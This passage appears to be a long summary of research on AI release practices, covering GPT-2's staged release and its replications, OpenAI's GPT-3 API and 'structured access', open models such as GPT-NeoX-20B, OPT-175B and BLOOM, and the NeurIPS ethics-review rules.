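Hugging Face, which then made a conversational AI product, trained its own version of GPT-2 and wrote in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. An employee told Shevlane that publishing first would have been unfair to OpenAI, given how much Hugging Face had borrowed from GPT-2, and that staff expected OpenAI to release the model soon. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator. It thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news, but it followed OpenAI's schedule out of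 respect for colleagues who had "thought hard about these issues".

These two companies held back out of courtesy, and NVIDIA seems to have done so because of publicity. They didn't need to agree with OpenAI about the danger. Cameron thought OpenAI had drawn enough attention to misuse to change what the press would ask of anyone releasing a large model. The effect lasted into early 2020, when Google withheld the weights of a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot, citing safety and bias, and Microsoft withheld those of a 17-billion-parameter language model.

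On 20 August 2019, OpenAI said that coordination was "difficult, but possible" and noted that nobody had yet published a model as large as the full GPT-2.

### OpenGPT-2 and CTRL

Two days after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, Gokaslan and Cohen published OpenGPT-2, their copy of the full model. They were master's students with no previous experience in language modelling, and they presented this as evidence against OpenAI's strategy, because if they could copy GPT-2, many other people could too. Gokaslan and colleagues also cited Grover to support Cohen's argument that defenders needed such models. On most tests, OpenGPT-2 scored slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the 774-million-parameter version.

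They succeeded where Leahy had failed partly because they started from Grover's code and kept most of its training settings. So the Grover team had withheld the weights of its own largest model but published much of what others needed to build an equivalent model.

The Brown students had emailed GPT-2's authors several times with technical questions and received no answer. They did not tell OpenAI's policy staff that they planned to publish. Solaiman and colleagues later wrote that OpenAI had largely been unable to learn how far replication efforts had got, but these students had written to OpenAI first. Leahy's example suggests that a reply might have affected their decision to publish, though they had firmer reasons for publishing than he did.

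In September, the software company Salesforce released CTRL, which had 1.6 billion parameters. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* called it the largest language model anyone had yet made public. Users steer it with more than 50 "control codes". Given the words "A knife", it writes a customer's review under one code and a horror story under another. Some researchers had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to control to be much use to a propagandist. That argument applied less well to CTRL, which users could direct to imitate posts from Reddit's page for conspiracy theories.

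Salesforce said releasing the model would help other researchers reproduce its results and defend against misuse. Its researchers also argued that scientists could not control misuse by regulating themselves. Before publishing, they consulted the Partnership on AI and members of the company's ethics council, but did not consult OpenAI. They asked users not to promote violence, hate or environmental destruction with the model, and conceded in their paper that the request had "no legal force".

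### How much time staged release gained

Shevlane estimates that about four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2. The lower figure roughly fits Grover, since an impostor might have obtained its largest version by email from late May. OpenGPT-2, the first public equivalent, appeared after six months, and CTRL after seven. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, more than ten weeks after OpenGPT-2.

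The estimate applies to people who needed to download a finished model. Anyone able to train their own could have had one sooner, and several groups did. When OpenAI released the full model, it acknowledged that "motivated actors can replicate language models without model release".

### Why some researchers did not wait

Shevlane blames the structure of the field for the breakdown. AI research is spread across many organisations, nearly 500 of which had papers at the ICML conference in 2020. More than half of those papers came from universities alone, which have little power to stop their researchers from publishing. Progress comes in small steps, so most of the methods needed to copy a model are already published. Researchers also earn credit for papers, especially on popular subjects, and a warning that a model is dangerous gives them another question to write about.

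The point about small steps fits these cases best. Grover took about two months because it could build on GPT-2's design, and OpenGPT-2 then reused Grover's code. The number of groups also mattered, since two students were enough to end the delay.

The rewards for publishing papers are a better explanation of why people built these models than of why they released them. Zellers and his colleagues got their paper into NeurIPS while the largest Grover was still available only on request. Leahy and the Brown students announced their work in blog posts, and wanted to make a point about OpenAI at least as much as they wanted to advance their careers.

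The power to stop publication explains even less of what happened. Shevlane argues that company laboratories could restrain their researchers because they had internal reviews, lawyers and policy staff, and this may well account for the caution at NVIDIA and Microsoft. But Salesforce also held a review, and then published CTRL in full. Nobody at the University of Washington forced Zellers to hold anything back, and Leahy had no laboratory to answer to. When Salesforce published CTRL, Zellers's team was still restricting its largest model, so in 2019 companies were not yet consistently more cautious than universities.

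Release practices also differed within a single company. Google's researchers withheld their chatbot a few months after Google's cloud programme had supplied free computing for Grover, Leahy's model, OpenGPT-2 and CTRL. That computing helps explain why the delay in releasing GPT-2 ended when it did. Students could not afford to train a model like GPT-2 without a sponsor, but the cost was low enough that a sponsor would cover it for the publicity. Gokaslan concluded that the barrier to replication was too low for staged release to work, but OpenAI's next model would cost at least ten times as much to train.

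## GPT-3, access through an API, and the open alternatives

In May 2020, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. Its design was much the same as GPT-2's, but training it took over 100 times as much computation. GPT-3 could often take on a new task without fine-tuning. A user wrote a prompt, a piece of text for the model to continue, with an instruction and perhaps a few examples. If the prompt gave "sea otter" with its French translation and then ended with "cheese", the right continuation was "fromage". GPT-3 could also write news articles that people generally could not tell from real ones, the ability that had worried OpenAI in GPT-2.

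OpenAI introduced GPT-3 far more quietly, with no blog post about the paper. Cameron told Shevlane that staff had delayed publication by months and then put out "just a really big, dull paper", because they did not want to hasten work on artificial general intelligence. The paper, which later won a prize at the NeurIPS conference, gave the main training settings, but OpenAI published neither the weights nor the training data. On 11 June, OpenAI opened its first commercial product, an API for GPT-3. By late July, the model was drawing attention because early users were showing on Twitter that it could write working software.

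### How the API changed control

People who downloaded GPT-2 could use it without OpenAI's involvement, but GPT-3's users never had a copy of the model. They logged in and typed prompts into a web page, or wrote programs that sent prompts automatically. Each prompt went to computers that OpenAI used in Microsoft's cloud, which ran the model and returned its continuation of the text. OpenAI could therefore examine or refuse any request.

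Developers who wanted to build GPT-3 into a product had to pass a review before launch. OpenAI asked how open-ended the product was, who would use it and how the developer would deal with misuse. A chatbot that answered only mathematics questions would probably pass, while a page that let anybody generate unlimited text on any subject would not. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes how a developer might build such a chatbot. The program puts each question into a template that begins with sample questions and answers, including a polite refusal to discuss a presidential election, in the hope that GPT-3 will follow the pattern. OpenAI could automatically check that every request still began with a required template. Robin, from OpenAI's policy team, said staff sometimes asked a developer for test accounts and tried the product themselves.

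After launch, OpenAI monitored the traffic. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), by March 2021 more than 300 applications were using the model, which was generating 4.5 billion words a day. Nobody could read that much, so staff built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, including one that looked for political content. In April 2021, it emerged that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI's monitoring had detected this, and the company asked the game's makers to add a filter. Players complained about their privacy and about the crudeness of the filter, which flagged the phrase "8-year-old laptop". With GPT-2, OpenAI could only search public websites for signs of misuse and had no means of stopping any it found.

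OpenAI could also end a customer's access, and said it would do so for uses such as harassment, spam and astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign). It could charge for access too. The service began as a free two-month trial, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020), and by early 2022 a dollar bought very roughly 10,000 words from the largest model. Limits on each customer's usage made GPT-3 harder to steal, because someone who collects enough of a model's output can train a new model to imitate it. Robin thought only one of the biggest customers could have collected enough.

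Monitoring worked poorly where misuse depended on context. In the summer of 2020, Liam Porr, a Berkeley undergraduate without an account, found a doctoral student who would run his prompts. For two weeks he posted self-help articles written by GPT-3 with very little editing, and one reached the top of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. OpenAI never intervened, and Porr stopped by choice. The articles themselves were harmless. His only misuse of the model was letting readers believe that a person had written them, which OpenAI could not detect from the text alone.

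After introducing the new controls, OpenAI discussed a wider range of risks. In 2019 it had talked mostly about fake text, but its rules for GPT-3 also listed sorting tweets by political sentiment, medical diagnosis and extracting personal information from data as risky uses. Shevlane argues that laboratories pay attention to the risks they have the means to reduce. He allows that GPT-3's greater ability and an extra year of thought could also explain the longer list.

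### OpenAI's reasons and Microsoft's licence

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the model. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Few organisations could run such large models themselves, so an API would let smaller companies use them. An API would also let OpenAI respond to misuse, whereas it could not adjust access to a published model that turned out to be harmful.

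The second reason was true in 2020, when by Leahy's estimate the hardware to run GPT-3 cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. But it only explains why OpenAI offered an API, not why it withheld the weights from organisations that could have run them.

The API's history suggests that money mattered at least as much as concern about misuse. Cameron recalled that researchers set it up around January 2020 for their own colleagues, because OpenAI learned more about a large model when more of its staff tried it. "Pretty quickly after that", people noticed they might have a product. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in 2019, which Cameron said gave OpenAI "a slight incentive to try and make some money". Robin nonetheless saw the API as "unfinished business from GPT-2", and Shevlane suspects that OpenAI would have kept the weights private for a long time even if it had never sold access.

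In September 2020, Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3. OpenAI (2020) announced the same deal without using the word "exclusive", and assured customers they would keep their API access. In Gizmodo's *Microsoft Lands Exclusive License for OpenAI’s Astonishing GPT-3 Model*, a Microsoft spokesperson said the licence gave the company "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3 model" for use in its own products.

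Fear of misuse cannot explain why OpenAI licensed GPT-3's code exclusively to Microsoft. If OpenAI had only wanted to keep the model away from careless or malicious users, it could have licensed the code to any company that accepted its safety rules. The exclusive licence kept out Microsoft's competitors, however careful they were.

Concern about misuse better explains the API itself, and later events further supported this explanation. OpenAI (2024) told the US government that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, two of GPT-3's successors. OpenAI could not have cut off the groups' access if they had been running the models on their own hardware. It did not estimate how much losing access hindered them.

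### Structured access

Shevlane calls arrangements like the GPT-3 API "structured access." The developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model under conditions it sets and can enforce. "Use controls" determine who may use the model and for what. A developer can build them into the model through training or apply them through procedures such as OpenAI's reviews. "Modification and reproduction controls" prevent users from altering the model or making their own version. Use controls are of little use without them, because anyone who can retrain a model can remove the safeguards built into it.

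The theory starts from the fact that a file of weights is both information that people can copy and share and a tool that they can run on the right computer. People had previously debated which information to withhold from publication. Shevlane argues that for a general-purpose model "there exists no sweet spot", since a user with too little information cannot run the model and a user with enough can do anything with it. Researchers at Microsoft faced this problem in 2019 with DialoGPT, a chatbot prone to offensive remarks. They published the model without the code for generating text from it, which made the file useless on its own, but anyone who found a substitute for the code online had the whole chatbot.

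An API lets people use a model without having a copy of it. Because the developer can cancel access, it can risk making mistakes and learn from them. OpenAI could not undo any of its GPT-2 releases, but with GPT-3 it could offer the largest model immediately and tighten the rules when it saw a problem.

One objection is that this concentrates power in the developer. Shevlane replies that governments can regulate a company that controls access, as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children, but have little control over a file that anyone can download. He also doubts that releasing models for download spreads power. Users gain the freedom to use a model as they like, but no say in what others do with it, and many AI systems mainly help people who are already powerful. An employee, for example, cannot use a workplace surveillance system to monitor the boss. As a further safeguard, he suggests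 an independent body that would host many developers' models and decide who may use them.

These replies depend on regulators and institutions that did not exist when the API opened. OpenAI wrote and enforced the rules for GPT-3 itself, which even Cameron thought was wrong in principle. He told Shevlane that "you don't want small companies" making such decisions, but that without regulation somebody had to.

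Structured access also does nothing to control ideas. The GPT-3 paper showed that a laboratory could get new abilities largely by making a familiar kind of model bigger, and Huawei and other companies were soon training large models of their own. Leahy, who by 2020 was working full-time on language models, thought that "99.9% of the damage of GPT-3" happened when OpenAI published the paper. If he was right, the API gave OpenAI close control over the model, which mattered less than the ideas in the paper.

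### What outside researchers could do with GPT-3

Over the API's first two years, OpenAI let in many more researchers, but they still could not look far inside the model.

At first, everybody needed OpenAI's approval to use GPT-3. The Middlebury Institute, which had studied extremist uses of GPT-2, was among the first partners. By September 2020, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for its academic programme, which offered free use to a very small number of researchers and gave priority to work on fairness. A few months after the launch, Cameron counted more than 15 universities on the platform, compared with GPT-2's four research partners. OpenAI could admit more universities because it no longer had to trust each one with a copy of the model. Some people got access informally. One researcher complained on Twitter about not having access and the next day thanked OpenAI's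 chief technology officer for providing it.

On 18 November 2021, OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list and said that better safeguards had made this possible. Anyone in a supported country could now sign up and experiment, although developers still needed approval to launch an application. In March 2022, Shevlane counted 152 supported countries, which did not include China or Russia.

Researchers with an account could study how GPT-3 behaved but could not examine its internals. Among the papers that Shevlane collected, one measured how truthfully it answered questions, another tested it on high-school mathematics, and a third found that it reproduced prejudice against Muslims. Outsiders also found abilities that OpenAI had missed. OpenAI's own researchers had tried to make GPT-3 write software, but customers got much better code by writing better prompts.

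| Research task | Possible through the API by early 2022? |
|---|---|
| Writing prompts, scoring answers, measuring bias | Yes, up to a usage limit |
| Seeing which next words the model considered likely | The top five, or more on request |
| Fine-tuning the model on new data | Yes, from December 2021, on OpenAI's computers |
| Reading activations (how strongly each artificial neuron responds to an input) | No |
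| Changing chosen weights or removing layers | No |
| Searching the training data | No |
| Comparing versions saved at different stages of training | No |

Activations matter for interpretability, the study of how a model produces its behaviour. Leahy described an experiment in which he and his colleagues read the activations of each layer of a GPT-type model they had trained themselves. For each layer, they trained a small classifier to judge from the activations whether a text was, for instance, rude. The classifiers did better the deeper the layer, except at the last layer, where performance collapsed. The second-to-last layer therefore held the most information about meaning. Nobody outside OpenAI and Microsoft could have run this experiment on GPT-3.

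Outside researchers could not see GPT-3's training data, which weakened even their studies of its behaviour. People were excited that GPT-3 seemed to do things nobody had trained it to do. A language researcher whom Shevlane calls Jan pointed out that without the data, no outsider could be sure the answers were not "somewhere on the internet". Shevlane suggests that OpenAI could have let researchers search the data without downloading it.

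Usage limits were a more ordinary problem. One researcher described a student who had to choose which experiments to run on the largest model before her monthly allowance ran out. A group on the free programme used so much that it became OpenAI's third-biggest customer for a couple of weeks, and staff had to talk to the group about the cost.

Robin thought the restrictions mattered less in practice than they seemed to. He said researchers still understood so little about small models that they did not need the largest ones to study how models work internally. That is a fair answer for someone developing a new method, but it does not help someone who wants to explain an ability that appears only in large models. GPT-3 was interesting largely because it had such abilities.

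OpenAI could also see what people used GPT-3 for, which nobody could learn by studying the model. It advertised a few applications but published no overall breakdown. Shevlane calls this a missed opportunity. Social scientists were testing whether readers believed propaganda written by GPT-3, while some customers were using the model to search documents, which carries different risks.

### EleutherAI's copies

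EleutherAI began in July 2020, a month after the API opened, as a group on the chat service Discord. Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started it for people who wanted, according to its own history, to "replicate GPT-3 in the open". Stella Biderman, who later led the group's research, told US senators that its founders thought OpenAI had stifled research on GPT-3's abilities, limitations and biases by not releasing the model.

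Copying GPT-3 was much harder than copying GPT-2. GPT-2 fitted on a single graphics processor, while GPT-3 had to be split across many machines, and Leahy said he could never have done this alone. Few universities could justify spending about $10 million on a model that would yield one paper. For its first models, EleutherAI used chips from the Google programme that had supplied the people who copied GPT-2. In March 2021 it released GPT-Neo, in versions with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and that June it released GPT-J, with 6 billion. Anyone could download either model and use it commercially.

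Jack Clark, who had by then left OpenAI, criticised Google's help. He wrote in March 2021 that Google publicised its principles for responsible AI while letting others release models that raised ethical problems, "via a process that lets it sidestep accountability". An EleutherAI member replied that the head of the Google programme knew exactly what the group was doing.

Google could not lend EleutherAI enough chips for a model of GPT-3's full size, and by December 2020 the group was ready to give up on building one. Then CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency-mining company moving into cloud computing, offered to let EleutherAI train a model on its hardware and give the model away. In return, EleutherAI would test the hardware and work out what customers needed for training large models. But a worldwide chip shortage delayed CoreWeave's orders.

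In February 2022, EleutherAI (2022) announced GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. The group delayed the public download by a week as a thank-you to its donors, then released the weights on 9 February under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people modify and sell them. It also published its training code and the Pile, the collection of text it had trained the model on, so researchers could check whether the model was repeating text from the Pile.

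Companies had helped EleutherAI at almost every step, sometimes without meaning to. It built its training code from NVIDIA's Megatron and Microsoft's DeepSpeed library. Microsoft also held the exclusive licence to GPT-3. EleutherAI took many of its training settings from OpenAI's paper because it lacked the resources to search for better ones.

### OPT-175B, BLOOM and a licence with conditions

A company, Meta, was the first to give outsiders the weights of a model as large as GPT-3. In May 2022, it announced OPT-175B, which it had trained on 992 NVIDIA processors. It published smaller versions for anyone to download, along with the training code and a logbook of problems during the run. Researchers had to apply for the full model. Meta considered applicants from universities, governments, civil-society groups and company laboratories, and its licence ruled out commercial use. Meta's researchers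 argued that restricted access to large models had slowed work on problems such as bias and toxic output.

Approved researchers could study and modify OPT-175B in ways they could not with GPT-3, such as reading its activations or altering its weights. Meta could choose who received the model but could not monitor how they used it or take it back. Shevlane had warned that people who receive a model in confidence may pass it on. This happened in 2023 with LLaMA, a later Meta model that researchers also had to apply for.

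BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, followed in July 2022. It came from BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers organised by the company Hugging Face. They trained it for nearly four months on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris, with a French state grant of computing time worth about €3 million. The training text covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. BigScience had complained that even researchers with access to models like GPT-3 lacked the training data and the checkpoints (versions saved during training). It published checkpoints for BLOOM and opened much of the training data to researchers.

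Anyone could download BLOOM's weights without applying, but they had to accept a Responsible AI Licence. The licence gave users broad rights to run, change and share the model, including commercially, but prohibited some uses, including giving medical advice, predicting who would commit a crime, and publishing text without disclosing that a machine had written it. Anyone who passed on the model, or a modified version, had to impose the same restrictions on the next user. The restrictions on use meant that BLOOM was not open source under the Open Source Initiative's widely used definition, which does not allow a licence to forbid particular uses.

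When Salesforce released CTRL in 2019, it could only ask people to use the model responsibly. Anyone who broke the terms of BigScience's licence, by contrast, lost the right to use its model and risked a lawsuit. That threat probably has some effect on a hospital or a software company, which has lawyers and a reputation to lose, but much less on an anonymous spammer. BigScience's rules resembled OpenAI's rules for GPT-3, but OpenAI saw every request and could refuse it, while BigScience would learn of a violation only if somebody reported it.

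No university built any of the open models alone. Volunteers built EleutherAI's models on borrowed hardware, a company paid for OPT, and a government paid for BLOOM. University researchers were among those who most wanted these models, and many worked on BLOOM, but they depended on others for computing power.

### Whether safety research needs the weights

EleutherAI's founders believed that opening up large models would make AI safer. Leahy expected much more powerful systems to follow, and thought researchers would prevent disasters only if they could monitor what was happening inside them. "No one knows what happens inside of GPT-3," he told Shevlane. He wanted academics without large budgets to help find out, and in VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI’s GPT-3* he objected to "having everything locked inside industry labs". OpenAI later acknowledged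 that published weights help academics study models' internals.

In 2019, a warning about setting a bad precedent had persuaded Leahy to keep his model private. He now thought that nobody knew how to make a very powerful system do what its makers intended, and that until somebody did, who had access was "basically trivial". He also blamed OpenAI for publishing the GPT-3 paper at all. These positions are compatible, because if publishing the paper did the damage, keeping the weights private mainly hindered people who wanted to understand the model.

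Robin worried that an open copy would undercut OpenAI's rules, especially with the least scrupulous users. A spammer whom OpenAI had cut off could switch to the copy, and a developer could skip OpenAI's review. Without a monopoly, OpenAI could prevent this only if every laboratory with a similar model imposed similar rules. Some laboratories did, including Cohere in Canada and AI21 Labs in Israel, which sold access to their own large models under guidelines much like OpenAI's. In several places, AI21's terms linked the company's own name to OpenAI's Charter.

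EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* argues that trying to keep such models from bad actors is futile. The group expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the damage, and thought actors with enough money would build their own models, as several companies already had. The hacking groups that OpenAI reported in 2024 are evidence against this, because they had government backing and still used a commercial service, presumably because it was better or easier to use than what they had at home. EleutherAI also left out spammers and petty fraudsters, who could never train a large model but might well download one.

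GPT-3's size made it hard to reproduce, which kept OpenAI's rules effective for longer than other laboratories' cooperation had with GPT-2. The first public equivalent of GPT-2 appeared after six months. After GPT-3's paper, almost two years passed before Meta offered its equivalent to approved researchers, and another two months before anyone could download BLOOM. Cameron had expected "a year, at best". Even then, few people had the hardware to run a model of that size. One Twitter user questioned what machine they were supposed to download EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B to, although it was much smaller.

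Shevlane proposed a way for researchers to study the inside of a private model without receiving its weights. They would send the developer a program to run their analysis, and the developer would run it on the model and return the results. Developers could also give deeper access to vetted researchers who agreed not to share anything that would help someone build a copy. Such a service would meet much of the need Leahy described, though researchers would still need the company's permission. OpenAI's API for GPT-3 did not offer such access, so in 2022 an outsider who wanted to study the inside of a large language model had to use one from EleutherAI, Meta or BigScience.

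## Ethics rules at AI conferences

OpenAI's controls on GPT-2 and GPT-3 covered one company's models. A conference's rules cover far more work, because researchers from universities and companies submit their papers to the same few conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest, published 1,898 papers in 2020. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) found that 61% came from universities alone, 6% from companies alone and 32% from the two together. In 2020 the NeurIPS organisers also began requiring every author to write about the work's possible effects on society, and began reviewing some papers on ethical grounds. They could now reject a paper because it was dangerous, though they rarely did.

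### From a 2018 proposal to NeurIPS 2020

In 2018, Brent Hecht and colleagues at the Future of Computing Academy, part of the Association for Computing Machinery, complained that computer scientists described the benefits of their work but left out large harms, including threats to democracy and the effect of automation on jobs. They proposed using peer review, which papers already had to pass, to make authors discuss the harms too.

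The NeurIPS organisers took up the idea after people objected to several papers at the 2019 conference. One organiser, whom Shevlane calls Taylor, gave him the example of a system that generated a picture of a speaker's face from a voice recording. A well-known AI ethics researcher had condemned it on Twitter as transphobic. Critics also attacked a system that predicted whether a news photograph came from a left-leaning or right-leaning publication and could alter politicians' faces to look more left-wing or right-wing. Shevlane thinks people objected in both cases to doubtful assumptions about the subject. Ethics review therefore began with a different worry from that of OpenAI, which feared that strangers would misuse a model because it worked well.

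For 2020, each paper had to include a broader impact statement, a passage on the work's possible good and bad consequences for society. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers submitting very theoretical papers could write that it did not apply. Taylor said the organisers had deliberately given little guidance because they expected the first year's statements to serve as examples for later authors.

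Technical reviewers could flag a paper for a separate ethics review. If the paper was otherwise likely to be accepted, it went to a pool of 22 ethics reviewers. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, reproduces the organisers' account of the process. Of the thirteen papers reviewed, the organisers rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition of changes. Some of the seven needed a thoroughly revised impact statement, and others needed problematic datasets removed.

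VentureBeat's *NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020) also reported four rejections. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022) states that in 2020 NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds, but the organisers' account contradicts this. The confusion probably comes from the organisers' narrower promise not to reject a paper solely because of its impact statement.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) notes that official information about the rejections was limited. The Computational Complexity post acknowledged that the four papers might have broken professional ethics or relied on biased data, but said there was "a fine line" between rejecting papers for those reasons and rejecting them for their results or research questions.

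### What authors wrote in 2020

The average statement was 169 words long, or about seven sentences. Ashurst and colleagues judged that 10% of papers had in effect opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". The share was 25% among theory papers and 2% among applied ones. It was 11% for papers from universities alone and 7% for papers from companies alone, but the company figure is based on only eight papers.

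Authors wrote more about benefits than harms. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times, while words for strengths outnumbered words for limitations by about two to one. Ashurst's team calls this count a crude proxy, since an author can mention a benefit to medicine without using those words. The team also suggests that some of the imbalance may have arisen because authors misunderstood the task, since funding bodies often ask applicants to describe "broader impacts" and mean benefits.

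For *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed 50 researchers, about three-quarters of whom had submitted a paper that year. Most of those who had submitted spent less than two hours on the statement. More than 75% of them believed it had not affected the decision on their paper, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge it. Of all respondents, 56% disagreed with framing the requirement as "broader impact". One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others said the exercise had made them think. The split over the framing was similar in universities and companies. The survey was small and open to anyone who saw it online, so these percentages are only a rough guide to opinion in the field.

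An academic whom Shevlane calls Khal blamed the poor quality of many statements on their inclusion in peer review. A reviewer who disliked an author's opinion about ethics might get the paper rejected, so authors kept to uncontroversial subjects such as climate change. Company researchers had another reason to be bland. Several interviewees said that lawyers and public-relations staff would check these researchers' statements, because a journalist could easily turn a frank one into a headline about a company admitting harm.

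GPT-3's paper was an exception. Its impact statement was the longest of the year at 4,337 words and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of its authors had worked mainly on that analysis. OpenAI had already spent more than a year arguing in public about such risks and had staff whose job was to study them, while few university groups could have spared anyone for this work.

### The change to a checklist

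In 2021, new organisers dropped the compulsory statement. They said authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. Authors instead filled in a checklist on reproducibility, good scientific practice and ethics, and one of its questions was whether they had discussed potential negative effects on society. They could put that discussion anywhere in the paper, but it now counted towards the page limit, which the organisers raised by one page. Ashurst and colleagues point out that authors could use the extra page for something else.

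The organisers expanded ethics review at the same time. Bengio, Raji and colleagues describe the review as "educational, not prohibitive" in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*. Ethics reviewers now saw all flagged papers, even those unlikely to be accepted, so that authors could learn from the comments.

| NeurIPS main track | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics reviewers | 22 | 105 |
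| Papers that received an ethics review | 13 | 250 |
| Accepted on condition of changes | 7 | 8 |
| Rejected on ethical grounds | 4 | 1 |

All eight papers accepted on condition of changes eventually appeared. The organisers rejected a ninth paper because there was not realistically enough time to make the required changes. A separate track for datasets joined the process late, and the organisers rejected one more paper from that track, partly for ethical reasons.

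From 2020 to 2021, the rejection rate among papers that went through ethics review fell from nearly a third to less than half a percent. Much of this fall came about because the review covered a broader set of papers. In 2020, the ethics reviewers saw only a handful of strong papers with suspected problems. In 2021, technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, sometimes only because they disliked a paper.

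Reviewers also flagged papers inconsistently, so whether a paper received an ethics review depended a good deal on who read it. In an experiment, two independent committees reviewed the same 882 submissions. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three. In about a quarter of cases where two ethics reviewers read the same paper, they disagreed on whether it had any ethical problem. Late in the process, the organisers searched the submissions for keywords and found unflagged papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices.

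Later organisers kept the system and recruited more people for it. In 2022, NeurIPS confirmed ethical issues in 31 submissions and judged four of them severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. Chen, Mackey and Poland report in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process* that 396 ethics reviewers volunteered in 2023.

Other conferences adopted versions of the rules. At the 2021 meeting of NAACL, a language conference, technical reviewers flagged 8% of main-track submissions, compared with about 3% at NeurIPS. By 2022, ICLR encouraged authors to write an ethics statement and allowed reviewers to flag papers, while ICML expected authors to point out and address any risks.

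### Objections that authors answered with new text

Shevlane argues that these rules changed how researchers wrote about risk far more than what they released. He read the public reviews of 14 papers, most of them from NeurIPS 2021. One paper described a way to identify people from how they play chess, and implied that the same approach might identify them from how they write. Its introduction presented chess as a step towards general tools for identifying people. After the ethics reviews, the programme chairs asked the authors to address the danger. The authors kept the same method but added a section that presented chess as a harmless setting in which to study the risks of such tools, and the conference accepted the paper.

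Another paper proposed an algorithm for steering the output of language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. The submitted version suggested that AI could help fight misleading content. An ethics reviewer objected that this was "an extremely complex socio-technical problem" and called the failure to acknowledge it "a key ethical weakness". The accepted version repeats the reviewer's description of the problem word for word. OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 for fear of deceptive text, but the reviewers of this paper, which offered a way to make such models easier to direct, objected mainly to its optimism.

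In a third case, from ICLR 2022, researchers cut back their discussion of ethics during review. Their paper was on reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding good actions, and they had warned in it that artificial general intelligence "might go out of human control". A reviewer said the warning lacked nuance and asked them to address the implications of their own paper. They replaced the warning with a sentence saying that they could foresee no negative social impact.

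The organisers' account mostly supports Shevlane. Bengio and colleagues write that in many cases ethics reviewers simply recommended more discussion. But reviewers sometimes asked for more, such as new experiments, a different dataset, or restrictions on who could receive the data or code. In 2020, some authors had to remove datasets. Shevlane treats the eight conditional acceptances of 2021 as evidence that redrafting was enough, but the organisers do not say how many of the eight needed only new text. The rules clearly had some effect on data, but neither Shevlane nor the organisers describe a team withholding a trained model because an ethics reviewer asked it to.

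Shevlane also accepts that added text can act as a warning label. One NeurIPS paper presented an AI method for reconstructing a full medical scan from a quick one, and the chairs asked its authors to say that nobody should use the method on patients without further study by medical professionals. A hospital's software supplier might heed such a warning, but somebody who wants to misuse a method has no reason to.

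### Why organisers did not try to stop publication

Physicists once asked a journal to delay publishing risky papers, which AI conferences have avoided doing. In 1939, an experiment by the Hungarian-American physicist Leo Szilard and others suggested that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Szilard feared that Nazi Germany would use such results to build a bomb. As a compromise, he and physicists at Columbia University agreed to send new papers on fission to the *Physical Review*, whose editors would record their receipt but publish them later. The record could help settle disputes over who had made a discovery first, so physicists could keep quiet without giving up the credit. The scheme failed when a French team published the key result in *Nature*.

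AI conferences have never offered this bargain. They give authors credit only when a paper appears, so anyone who holds back a result risks losing the credit to somebody else. Even a good bargain can achieve little if some researchers stay outside it. One team was enough to end the fission scheme, as two students were to end the delay in releasing GPT-2, and many more groups work on AI than worked on fission in 1939.

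Preprints make the problem worse. NeurIPS (2026) still lets authors post them, as long as they do not say where they have submitted the paper, so an ethics reviewer may be judging a paper that anyone can already read. Rejecting it would deny the authors some prestige, but the method would remain public, as would any code or weights they had already put online.

A conference could have done little about GPT-3, whose paper had already been public for months when NeurIPS met. The organisers gave it a best paper award, which Shevlane takes as a sign that ethics review was never meant to block work that many people considered risky. Rejecting the most dangerous papers could also mean rejecting the best ones. Shevlane asked an AI safety researcher, whom he calls Charlie, whether the two would often be the same, since the best papers do most to make AI more capable. Charlie replied, "Yeah, roughly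 something like that."

The award is weak evidence that the organisers ignored risk, because the paper discussed its model's dangers at greater length than any other paper that year, and OpenAI controlled who could use the model. It is stronger evidence that they did not require openness, because they gave one of the conference's highest honours to a paper about a model whose weights and training data outsiders could not examine. OpenAI lost no scientific prestige by withholding both, so other companies had little reason to fear that secrecy about their models would keep them out of the main conferences.

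A single paper is also hard to judge. Most NeurIPS papers describe methods that might become part of almost any AI system. Backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust a neural network's weights during training, dates from a 1986 paper, and all of deep learning now depends on it. No reviewer in 1986 could have predicted the consequences. Hecht's group had hoped to address harms to democracy and employment, which come from many papers and products together.

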